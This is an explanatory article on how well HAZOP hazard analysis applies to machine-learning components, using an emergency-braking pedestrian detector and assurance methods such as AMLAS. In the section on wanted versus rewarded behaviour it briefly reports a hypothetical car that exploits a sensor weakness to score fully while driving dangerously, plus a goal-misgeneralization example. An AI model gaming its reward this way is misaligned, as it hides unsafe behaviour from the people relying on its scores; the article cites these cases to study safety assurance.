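# Limits of HAZOP guideword analysis for machine-learning models, language models and agents

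## How a HAZOP study works and what it takes for granted

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured way for a team of engineers to find how a design could hurt people or stop working, ideally before anyone builds it. The team takes the design one part at a time, writes down what that part should do, and runs through a short list of prompts called guidewords (NO, MORE, REVERSE and so on). For each guideword, the team asks how the part could depart from its intended behaviour and what would follow. Chemical engineers invented the method for pipes and vessels. It has since spread to railways, robots and software, and more recently to systems with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. How well it works on these systems depends on what the method requires of the system under study.

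HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963, three people met there three days a week for four months to review the design of a new phenol plant. They started with an older technique that asks what the alternatives to each design choice are, but ended up asking about deviations instead. H. G. Lawley published the first paper on the method in the open literature in 1974, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to that paper. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has had an international standard for it, IEC 61882, since 2001. The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016), includes examples from outside the chemical industry, such as automatic train protection and a procedure for sounding horns in a train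 yard.

### The procedure

A typical team has about six people. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, lists the plant's designers, the engineers who will install and start it up, operators and maintenance staff, and at least one person who knows the chemistry but has had little to do with the project. A leader runs the meetings and a recorder writes down the conclusions. The meetings usually start as soon as a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments exists, while changes are still cheap.

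The team first picks a node, the part it will study separately. In a chemical plant this is usually a length of pipe or a vessel, but it can also be a step in a procedure. The team then identifies the design intent, the range of behaviour the designer wants or specifies for that part. For a feed pipe, the intent might be to carry a particular liquid from storage to a tank at a given rate and temperature. Next, the team chooses a parameter, a property such as flow, pressure, temperature or composition, and combines it with each guideword in turn. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, writes this as guideword + parameter = deviation, so NO + flow gives "no flow".

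The classical list has seven guidewords, and the standard adds four for timing and order. The meanings here follow *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016), which adapts them from the standard's first edition.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No part of the intention happens, and nothing else happens instead | No forward flow |
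| MORE | Quantitative increase | Flow, pressure or temperature too high |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Flow, pressure or temperature too low |
| AS WELL AS | The whole intention happens, with something added | Water, air or oil in the liquid |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | One ingredient of a mixture missing |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Liquid runs backwards |
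| OTHER THAN | Something quite different replaces the intention | The line is in start-up, shutdown or maintenance |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong by the clock | Flow starts ten minutes too soon or too late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong in the sequence | Flow starts before an operator has closed the drain |

Not every pairing of a guideword with a parameter makes sense. "No temperature" is meaningless, and "as well as flow" takes some thought. For the latter, Primatech suggests asking what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. One answer is a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe. The guidewords are meant to prompt this kind of discussion, and a team that copies deviations from a standard list will probably miss some that matter.

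For each deviation the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, and notes any safeguard, meaning a protection that the design already has. It then decides whether to ask for an action. Pumfrey gives a fragment of such a study, taken from the work of Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at ICI. Pumps move a liquid hydrocarbon from storage into a settling tank, and the tank feeds a reactor. These are three of the rows for flow:

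| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No flow | Storage has run out of hydrocarbon | Reactor loses its feed; polymer forms in the heat exchanger | Ensure good communication with the storage area; fit a low-level alarm on the settling tank |
| NO | No flow | Transfer pump fails (motor fault, power loss, corroded impeller) | As above | The low-level alarm covers this too |
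| MORE | More flow | Someone bypasses the level control valve by mistake | Settling tank overfills | Fit a high-level alarm; check the size of the overflow; lock the bypass when not in use |

Kletz's fragment has no separate column for safeguards, though many worksheets have one. The team finds different problems when it changes the parameter. When it applies MORE to pressure instead of flow, it finds that someone could close a valve while the pump is still running, which would expose the line to the pump's full pressure.

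A deviation counts as a safety problem only if it has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. For other deviations, the team records why the design is acceptable. Some older studies listed only the hazardous deviations, which left no record of what the team had considered and dismissed. For each safety problem, the team proposes changes, weighs their cost, and names someone to carry out each one. Any new demand on the design, such as the low-level alarm, becomes a derived safety requirement. The team then repeats the process for the next line. Primatech estimates that a small node takes two hours and a complex one takes four to six, sometimes more.

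### From pipes to data

In the 1990s several groups adapted HAZOP to software by treating the data moving between components as the flow. Pumfrey developed one of the more thorough versions, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). It treats each transmission as a service that delivers a piece of information with a specific value at a particular time. Its five guidewords cover the ways this can go wrong: the data never arrives (omission), arrives when nothing should (commission), arrives early, arrives late, or has an incorrect value. An earlier version had separate prompts for each data type, but engineers who tried it on an aircraft subsystem found the tight definitions too restrictive and asked for the general words back. The analyst works backwards from the system's outputs, so the effects of a bad output are already recorded by the time an internal flow is examined.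 Before applying any guideword to a flow, the analyst also checks that its intended operation is safe, a step missing from Pumfrey's outline of the classical method.

### A component whose rules nobody wrote

SHARD grew up around conventional software, where a programmer has written the instructions that produce each piece of data. A neural network, the commonest kind of learned component, comes about differently. It is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To build one that finds pedestrians, engineers collect images and mark the pedestrians in each. Training starts from more or less random weights. A program feeds in some images and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the network's output gets further from the marks. Calculus then shows which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and the program takes a small step in that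 direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss, and *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step across the whole collection many times, and then the engineers count the errors on images they had held back. The engineers choose the data, the shape of the formula and the loss, but nobody writes a rule about legs, coats or shadows. The result is a file of numbers. In *Safety*, a set of lecture slides for software engineers, Kaestner describes this as training with "no explicit requirements or design insights".

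### The pedestrian detector

SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system, is a good test case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system with a full safety argument for its learned component. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it should work, is deliberately narrow and centres on rural roads.

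SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead and a simple calculation to find the time to collision for each one on the car's path. When that time falls below four seconds, a trained network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not, using the part of the camera image where the radar found it. A separate check rejects inputs that do not resemble the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the input passes the check, the braking module applies full power. The top-level requirement is that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

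The system can fail to do what that sentence describes in two ways, and Borg and colleagues assessed both. If it misses a pedestrian, the harm is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes because the network has labelled something else, such as a traffic cone or an animal, as a person, the harm can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. An earlier paper on the same system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), treated false braking as the main danger because it can cause rear-end collisions.

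Borg and colleagues found these hazards in a risk-assessment workshop and did not fill in a HAZOP worksheet. It is easy enough to start one from their design. Take the network's report to the braking module as the node. The intent is to report every pedestrian on a collision course, and nothing else, as soon as the time to collision drops below four seconds. Three illustrative rows might look like this:

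| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No report, though a pedestrian is in the road | Posture or clothing that is rare in the training images | Car does not brake; pedestrian probably dies unless the driver reacts | Driver can brake | Collect more such images and test on them separately |
| OTHER THAN | Report of a pedestrian where there is a traffic cone | Cone resembles pedestrians in the training images | Full braking for no reason; car behind may hit | Check that rejects unfamiliar inputs | Include cones in training and testing |
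| LATE | Report comes with well under four seconds left | Network misses the first few images, or runs too slowly | Car hits the pedestrian, though at lower speed | Braking always uses full power | Set a minimum image rate and a limit on missed images |

The actions for LATE resemble requirements that SMIRK already has. Borg and colleagues require at least ten images a second and, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, that the network miss any one pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. The classical guidewords seem to fit fairly well here, although some researchers reword them for perception.

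Kaestner does the same exercise for the braking function, using the one-line specification "apply maximum braking". A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check an output against. LESS gives weak braking, LATE gives a two-second delay, and REVERSE gives a command to accelerate. In the slides, perception is then left as an exercise for the students, who must first write its specification.

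### What the method takes for granted

A HAZOP study assumes that somebody can state the design intent, and its other assumptions depend on this one. A deviation is a departure from that intent. IEC tells the team to divide a system into parts whose intent it can adequately define. According to Primatech, an incomplete statement of intent leads directly to missed scenarios, and teams often produce one by picking parameters from a checklist.

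The method also assumes that a system can be divided into parts, called nodes. The team studies each node by itself and follows the effects along known connections to the next. Primatech accepts that there is no single correct way to divide a plant. It expects different divisions to give equivalent results, but adds that nobody has proved this empirically. For events that affect the whole process at once, such as a flood or a power cut, practitioners add a "global" node to represent it.

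The number of candidate deviations is roughly the number of nodes, times the parameters for each node, times the guidewords, and people have to discuss the resulting list, which can be slow. For a robot that helps patients stand up, Guiochet gets 54 candidates from a single task by applying six guidewords to nine conditions. In the aircraft trial of SHARD, Pumfrey's team of five took two days to get through seven data flows, partly because some members could not read the design notation. The team did confirm a suspected hazard that the previous analysis had not described.

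Each deviation should also be an event with a cause, such as a pump stopping or someone leaving a valve shut. Primatech explains how to keep the deviation and cause columns separate: a check valve installed backwards is a deviation, and poor maintenance is its cause. Pumfrey has the team look for causes in failed components and unsuitable design. If the team can't find a plausible cause, it records its reasons and drops the deviation.

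Qi and colleagues point out that HAZOP also assumes a problem can arise only when something departs from the intended design. If every part behaves exactly as intended, the team has no deviations to record, which is why SHARD needs a separate step to check that the intended operation is safe.

Finally, the design must not change between studies. IEC requires the completed study to match the final design intent and advises regular reviews in case the intent or the hazards have changed. For software, Pumfrey adds that an analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs significantly from the design the analysts studied.

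## Why a trained model has no design intent to deviate from

For a learned component, nobody may be able to write down the design intent, and then a HAZOP team seems to have nothing to work from. The objection goes like this:

1. A deviation is a departure from something, so it needs a reference.
2. In a HAZOP study, the reference is a statement of what the part should do.
3. For the tasks that engineers give to machine learning, people usually cannot write such a statement.
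4. So for most outputs of a trained model, the word "deviation" has no meaning.

A deviation is by definition a departure from some reference, so HAZOP needs one. It is less obvious that the reference must be written down, because people can often see that an output is wrong without having a rule for it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can write such a reference for a trained model. Engineers have debated that claim mainly in connection with ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. The debate also applies to HAZOP, since both start from an account of what each part should do.

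### The two obstacles

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed whether each software requirement in ISO 26262 still made sense for a trained model. They found two general obstacles. The first is lack of specification, meaning that nobody has a complete statement of what the component should do. The second is non-interpretability, meaning that people can't read a neural network's weights the way they read a program.

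The standard recommends dozens of methods for testing and for verification, which means checking each stage of a design against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of these methods engineers could still use, counting the highly recommended ones double.

| What the engineers have | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
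| A specification but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

They give no score for a component with both problems, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. This combination is awkward for HAZOP. Engineers who inherit an old program without documents can read the code, work out what it was for, and use that as the design intent, but they can't do the same with a file of weights.

Salay and Czarnecki see the missing specification as the reason for training a component, because engineers who could say exactly what it should do could program it. They propose a rule that engineers must program a component if a programmed one could acceptably meet the safety requirement. Engineers would have to program "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar, laser sensors and ordinary signal processing can do the job. They would use machine learning for "Detect all pedestrians within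 10 metres", because a programmed component couldn't acceptably meet that requirement. Under this rule, engineers would train only the components whose behaviour nobody could fully specify.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by setting a broader requirement. For example, a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. This wouldn't work for SMIRK, the emergency braking system from the previous section, which has to tell people from traffic cones because full braking for a cone can also kill someone.

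The rule has exceptions, which the "usually" in the argument allows for. For example, an engineer could train a network to imitate a slow program whose behaviour is already defined, and a HAZOP team could then use that definition as its reference. Perception is harder. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that it may be "inherently unspecifiable", citing evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still gives "how would one specify that there is a car in an image" as an open question.

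### What counts as a pedestrian

SMIRK is required to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "Imminent" means less than four seconds away, but the meaning of "pedestrian" is less clear.

Salay and Czarnecki try to pin the word down with a pair of rules. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. And anything that is a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall:

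$$\text{complete standing figure} \Rightarrow \text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow \text{under 8 feet tall}$$

(The 2017 paper used nine feet.) A person in a wheelchair, a person with a missing arm and a person whose head is behind a sign all fail the first condition but meet the second, as does a dog. The rules don't settle whether something that meets only the second condition is a pedestrian, and many of the people a car might hit are in this group. The first condition is also too broad, because a shop-window mannequin meets it. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a further rule about context, that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window.

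The words in the rules are also a problem, because the network receives a grid of pixels and nobody can define "leg" or "torso" in pixels any better than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

Engineers can write requirements that look much more exact. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a network that draws a box around each pedestrian. The box may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Anyone can measure this once somebody has marked where the pedestrian is. But if a child is standing behind a parked car with only a head and one arm showing, the smallest box around the whole person has to include legs that nobody can see, and two careful people could draw it differently.

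In some of the awkward cases, the intent is clear and the rule is at fault. Everyone agrees that the car should brake for the person in the wheelchair and should not brake for a life-size poster of a person or a reflection in a window. The half-hidden child is harder because the designers may never have decided how much of a child has to be visible before a missed detection counts as a failure. If they haven't, there is no design intent for that case.

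For most images of a road, people would agree on the right answer without a written rule, and a wrong answer would be a deviation in the ordinary sense. The conclusion that "deviation" has no meaning for most outputs is therefore too strong. But people have no way to work out the wrong answers in advance. A HAZOP team meets before the car has encountered any of these scenes, so someone on the team has to think of a scene with a wheelchair, for example.

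### Wanted, rewarded and actual behaviour

If nobody can write the design intent, perhaps the team can use the training data instead. The National Academies describe a learned component's specification as its set of training examples, but add that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming that an input between two examples should get a response between theirs.

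Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification, because it covers only its own members, while a specification also covers unseen inputs, potentially infinitely many. Comparing the model with its training set also reveals little, since training has already fitted the model to that data.

Part of the confusion is that "what the model is meant to do" can refer to different things. SMIRK's designers want the car to brake for anyone it is about to hit. The training objective rewards only agreement with the labels that people attached to a particular collection of images. The trained network computes some function of the pixels that happened to score well, which need not match either goal.

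What the designers want and what training rewards can differ for ordinary reasons. Someone labels an image wrongly, or the loss is an average, so training gives up accuracy on rare scenes to gain it on common ones. Salay and colleagues imagine a more unusual case, in which a car loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is, which earns it full marks even though it drives dangerously.

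Specifying the right goal doesn't guarantee that a program learns it either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that learn a wrong goal, which works well in training but fails in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing program rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, so the program learned to go to the end and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. A detector has no goals, but it can similarly learn the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

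Each of these would make a poor design intent. What the designers want is the right reference, but it isn't written down. The training objective is exact, but the network that looks for snow fits it very well as long as the bears in the data are standing in snow. If the team takes the network's actual behaviour as the reference, nothing the network does can be a deviation.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. A network can learn a function that no one can specify, but this only appears to close the gap, the paper argues, because engineers must still show that the learned function matches the intention, which is about as hard as specifying it. In the paper's example, a network gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame,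 which looks the same to a person, it gives the object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and 67% of being a road sign.

### Fifty networks from one design

There is experimental evidence that a training recipe doesn't fix what a model will do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the usual way of testing a network *f*, which estimates its average loss on fresh data from the same source *P* as the training data:

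$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is its correct label, and *ℓ* is the loss on that one example. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different networks for which this number is about equally low.

The paper illustrates the idea with a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* measures how easily the disease spreads and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, the data fit both *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 1.2 with *D* = 1. About 30% of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair of values, but only about 1.5% does with the second. A curve-fitting program will return whichever pair its starting guess leads to.

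For the main experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. They also took BiT, a much larger network that others had already trained on a huge image collection, and ran its final training 30 times. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, artificially damaged ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

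| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs. On some of the damaged photographs, their scores varied at least ten times as much, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the damaged ones. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

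Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average. The differences between copies are small by comparison, so the seed is not the main reason these networks fail. But the disagreement between copies matters a good deal to a HAZOP team, because all 50 have the same design documents and the team would fill in one worksheet for all of them. When two copies label the same chair differently, the team cannot tell from the documents which one has departed from the design.

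D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 copies of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

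Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source, the error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the first set did worst on this one. Every run started from identical weights, so the order of the recordings probably accounts for much of the difference. The seed also affected how unequally the model treated groups of speakers. In 23 of 30 comparisons, it mattered more than how heavily the model was designed to compress sound. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, that fell to 6 of 30.

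One response is to train several copies and keep the best one, but this works only some of the time. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares copies by how often one can prove that a small change to the input won't alter the answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing among networks with equal scores by adding application-specific criteria, which someone still has to define.

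### Thin statements of intent in ordinary plants

Chemical engineers could reply that their own studies rarely start from a full specification either. Baybutt (2014), in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies*, calls HAZOP the most common method of its kind in the world, but confirms that teams often work from a checklist. Primatech's *Design Intent for HAZOP Studies* adds that no universal standard defines what a statement of intent should contain, and that most textbooks say little about it. Burton and colleagues also acknowledge that matching a specification to people's intentions is a general problem with complex systems. HAZOP would therefore rarely work if it required a complete statement of intent.

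This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a missing specification rules the method out, but it gives less reassurance that the method will work well on a trained model. Baybutt attributes the thin statements of intent to a poor understanding of the method, and Primatech recommends that the team write out the intent for each node when they reach it and take the parameters from that. If the team has forgotten about temperature, an engineer can add a range, and every later reading is either inside or outside it. Adding wheelchairs to the definition of a pedestrian does much less, because the definition still leaves out mobility scooters, people lying in the road, and whatever else nobody mentioned.

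People also fill gaps while a system is running. *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach* (2024) uses the example of driving from York to London, a goal that leaves nearly all the details unspecified. A human driver decides them on the way. When designers automate the driving, the machine has to make those decisions, and a network can base them only on its training.

Salay and colleagues offer a better defence of guidewords. They point out that "identify pedestrians" is abstract but can be complete as a high-level requirement, and that engineers can trace it to the hazards it addresses. A learned component also fails in a familiar way, by giving the wrong output for some input, so the SMIRK worksheet could have a row for "no report, though a pedestrian is in the road" that everyone in the room would understand. The causes are harder to fill in. An engineer who knows pumps could probably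 list every way that Kletz's transfer pump might stop. For the detector, the cause was "posture or clothing that is rare in the training images", so the team would know to look for such images but not which ones.

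## Substitutes for the missing design intent

A HAZOP team that can't state the design intent of a learned component can still compare its output with a substitute. The six main substitutes are safety requirements passed down from the hazards of the whole vehicle, the conditions the system was built for, the labelled data, what was actually in the road, the performance of a competent person, and properties that engineers can check without knowing the right answer. The same output often counts as a deviation from one substitute but not from another.

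Suppose a car with the SMIRK emergency braking system is on a rural road at dusk, and someone in a dark coat is crossing ahead. The radar tracks an object in the car's path, and the time to collision drops below four seconds. The network finds no pedestrian in the camera image, so the car doesn't brake. With the classical guidewords, this is NO + report of a pedestrian, though Molloy and McDermid have written a separate set of guidewords for perception. Whether the missed pedestrian counts as a deviation depends on the reference used in place of design intent.

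### Requirements passed down from the hazards

The University of York's method, AMLAS, starts with what could go wrong for the whole vehicle and works down to the network. It dates from the 2021 *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full, with a worked example about stop signs.

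The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. The engineers decide how many misses per 1,000 miles they would accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images of each sign as the car approaches, so they can work out how many of those images the detector has to get right. Braking distance determines how far from the sign it must do this. The resulting requirements are to detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

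The requirements so far would apply equally to a component without machine learning. The engineers then translate them into something they can measure on a trained model. In the example, the model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, damage and light. This score combines missed signs, false reports and badly placed boxes.

A guideword now has a fairly exact meaning. NO means a missed sign, which counts as a deviation when the misses exceed the limit. AS WELL AS means a report of a sign that isn't there. The team also knows why each deviation matters, because every requirement traces back to a hazard.

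SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, and the dusk case shows how the meaning can change on the way down. Read literally, the car broke its top-level requirement, because it didn't brake for an imminent collision with a pedestrian. The requirement on the network is to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios", and dusk is not a valid scenario for SMIRK. Even at noon, a single missed image would not settle the matter, since Borg and colleagues allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. (Numerical targets like this one don't fit easily into a method built around single events.)

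Mistakes higher up also pass down to the component. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, require a detector to find pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. They assume a car travelling at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h each second, and give its stopping distance as about 50 metres. By that arithmetic it would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres:

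$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 5.6} \approx 25 \text{ m}$$

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration from braking. The 50 metres is how far the car would travel in three seconds without slowing down. This error is on the safe side, but a team studying the detector would take the 50 metres as given, so it probably wouldn't notice an unsafe error either.

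### The operational design domain

Engineers usually write an operational design domain as a structured list of conditions. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Conditions can depend on each other, so a car might have a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. An international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), developed from this work and includes illumination as an attribute. BSI has since turned its document into a guide to the ISO standard, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025).

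SMIRK's short list includes a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead.

With this reference, the team applies guidewords to the surroundings instead of the network. LESS + light gives dusk, MORE + rain gives a downpour, and AS WELL AS gives a second pedestrian. Of the six references, this one is closest to ordinary HAZOP, because light and rain are quantities with units, like flow and temperature. Going through the list also prompts the team to consider dusk, even if nobody has thought about pedestrians in dark coats.

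The deviation is then that SMIRK was switched on at dusk. The network's miss doesn't count as one, because nobody designed the network to work at dusk. For driver-assistance systems, BSI advises that drivers should not be able to activate a feature when the conditions for using it aren't met, so the natural action is to fit a light sensor and a lock-out.

That action would close the worksheet row but leave the person in the road with no automatic braking. The operational design domain also doesn't help identify failures inside it, such as a pedestrian missed at noon because of an unusual posture. Its boundary can be vague too. Gauerhof and colleagues specify "daylight", where SMIRK specifies an overhead sun. People could disagree about whether early dusk is daylight, but a limit in lux, the unit of illumination, would settle the question.

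The car also has to detect when it has left its domain. The National Academies point out that a learned component used for this will make errors too. SMIRK checks for unfamiliar images, but only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can't catch the miss at dusk. The check could also reject a correct detection because the image looked too dark.

### Labelled examples

Chatbot developers can at least describe in prose how they want the model to behave, but engineers working with images mostly have to show what they want with examples. Zeller's slides for Siemens, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, call this "specification by example" and list it among the reasons such systems are hard to assure.

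Each example is an image with boxes around the objects in it and a class for each box. AMLAS adds written requirements that the dataset as a whole be relevant to where the system will operate, complete in the conditions it covers, accurately labelled, and balanced between classes. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so someone has to remove the signs that don't exist on British roads. There are also too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones.

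A guideword can apply to either the model or the collection of images. For the model, NO means that it misses a labelled pedestrian. This works only for labelled images, and the car will never see those exact images again. The guidewords are more useful for finding hazards in advance when they are applied to the collection. NO then means that a kind of scene is missing, LESS that there are too few examples of it, and OTHER THAN that a label is wrong.

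Gauerhof and colleagues did something close to this, though without guidewords, for JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. They wrote down what the data should contain and compared it with what was there. They found no sunsets, no fog, nobody running and nobody with a disability. In most of the images the pedestrians were also much nearer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide. The detector they trained on this collection missed about 47% of unobstructed pedestrians who were 50 to 75 pixels tall, but only 8% of those who were 100 to 200 pixels tall. (Both figures are averages over several false-alarm levels.)

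The same exercise reveals gaps in SMIRK. Its developers took pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue: men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. None are girls, although the developers gave fairness a high priority.

The team can use the labelled data to judge the missed pedestrian only if the data includes images taken at dusk. If it doesn't, the team has found a gap in the reference data and can ask for dusk images. That is a good result, but finding the gap depends on someone having put "lighting" on the list of things to check.

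### What was actually in the road

"Ground truth" here means the facts about a scene, such as where a person was standing, whether or not anyone labelled them. Engineers also use the term loosely, often for the labels. A requirement can refer to the facts directly. For example, both SMIRK and the detector for crossings have to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. In a simulator, that position is easy to get because the program put the pedestrian there. Outside a simulator, engineers need a second source, such as a laser scanner or a test track with a dummy at a surveyed position.

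NO now means that there was a pedestrian and the network didn't report one. This is what most people would mean by a missed pedestrian. The dusk case is plainly a deviation, and would be one even if the image were too dark for anyone to see the coat.

The main weakness of ground truth is that it doesn't separate a badly trained network from a camera that recorded too little. The National Academies treat these as different problems, because in low light the image itself can be ambiguous, and no amount of training will recover a person who isn't in the pixels. The action might then be a better camera or brighter headlights. Taken literally, ground truth also counts it as a network error when the network fails to detect a child completely hidden behind a van. A laser scanner can establish that a solid object 1.7 metres tall is at a certain spot, but not whether a mannequin counts as a pedestrian.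 Ground truth also doesn't help a HAZOP team think of scenes in advance.

### What a competent person would see

When human performance is the baseline, a network's error on an impossible task does not count as a failure. Paterson and colleagues use this baseline for fog, where the aim is a detector that spots stop signs at least as well as a highly competent driver. Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020 to apply it to rotated or otherwise transformed images, so that if a driver can still detect the object, the network should too. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) states the same rule in its title.

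If a competent driver's perception substitutes for the design intent, the guideword NO means that the network reports nobody when the driver would have seen someone. This identifies the failures that look absurd to people, such as missing a pedestrian in plain view because the photograph is slightly tilted.

Writing down the baseline requires testing people. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, showed each marked object to at least 11 people and recorded the share who chose each answer, called a soft label. For the person in the dark coat, one could show people the scene in progressively dimmer light to find the level at which they stop seeing anyone. A miss in brighter light than that is a deviation. If six out of 11 people see a pedestrian, the baseline is undecided. Studying a still image is also easier than driving with four seconds left,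 so testing people on each could give different answers.

Human vision seems too weak a reference for an emergency brake. SMIRK's safety argument relies on the driver to brake when the network misses a pedestrian. If the network only has to match the driver, both may fail on the same dark evenings, when the driver most needs help. The car also has a radar, which doesn't depend on daylight, so there is no obvious reason to limit the requirement to what a person can see.

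### Properties that need no right answer

Sometimes engineers don't know the correct output for an image but do know how two outputs should be related. If the network finds a pedestrian in a picture, it should still find that pedestrian when the picture is slightly darker. Software testers call this a metamorphic property. Let *f* be the network, *x* an image, and *d*ₑ(*x*) the same image darkened by an amount *e*:

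$$f(x) = \text{pedestrian} \;\Rightarrow\; f(d_e(x)) = \text{pedestrian} \quad \text{for every } e \le e_{\max}$$

Somebody has to choose the limit *e*ₘₐₓ, because the model should detect no pedestrian in a completely black image. A computer can then check the property on any number of unlabelled images.

The guideword describes the change to the input. LESS + light means a darker image, and the deviation is that the pedestrian disappears from the output. For the dusk case, the engineers could take daytime images of people in dark coats, lower the brightness, and see when the network stops detecting them.

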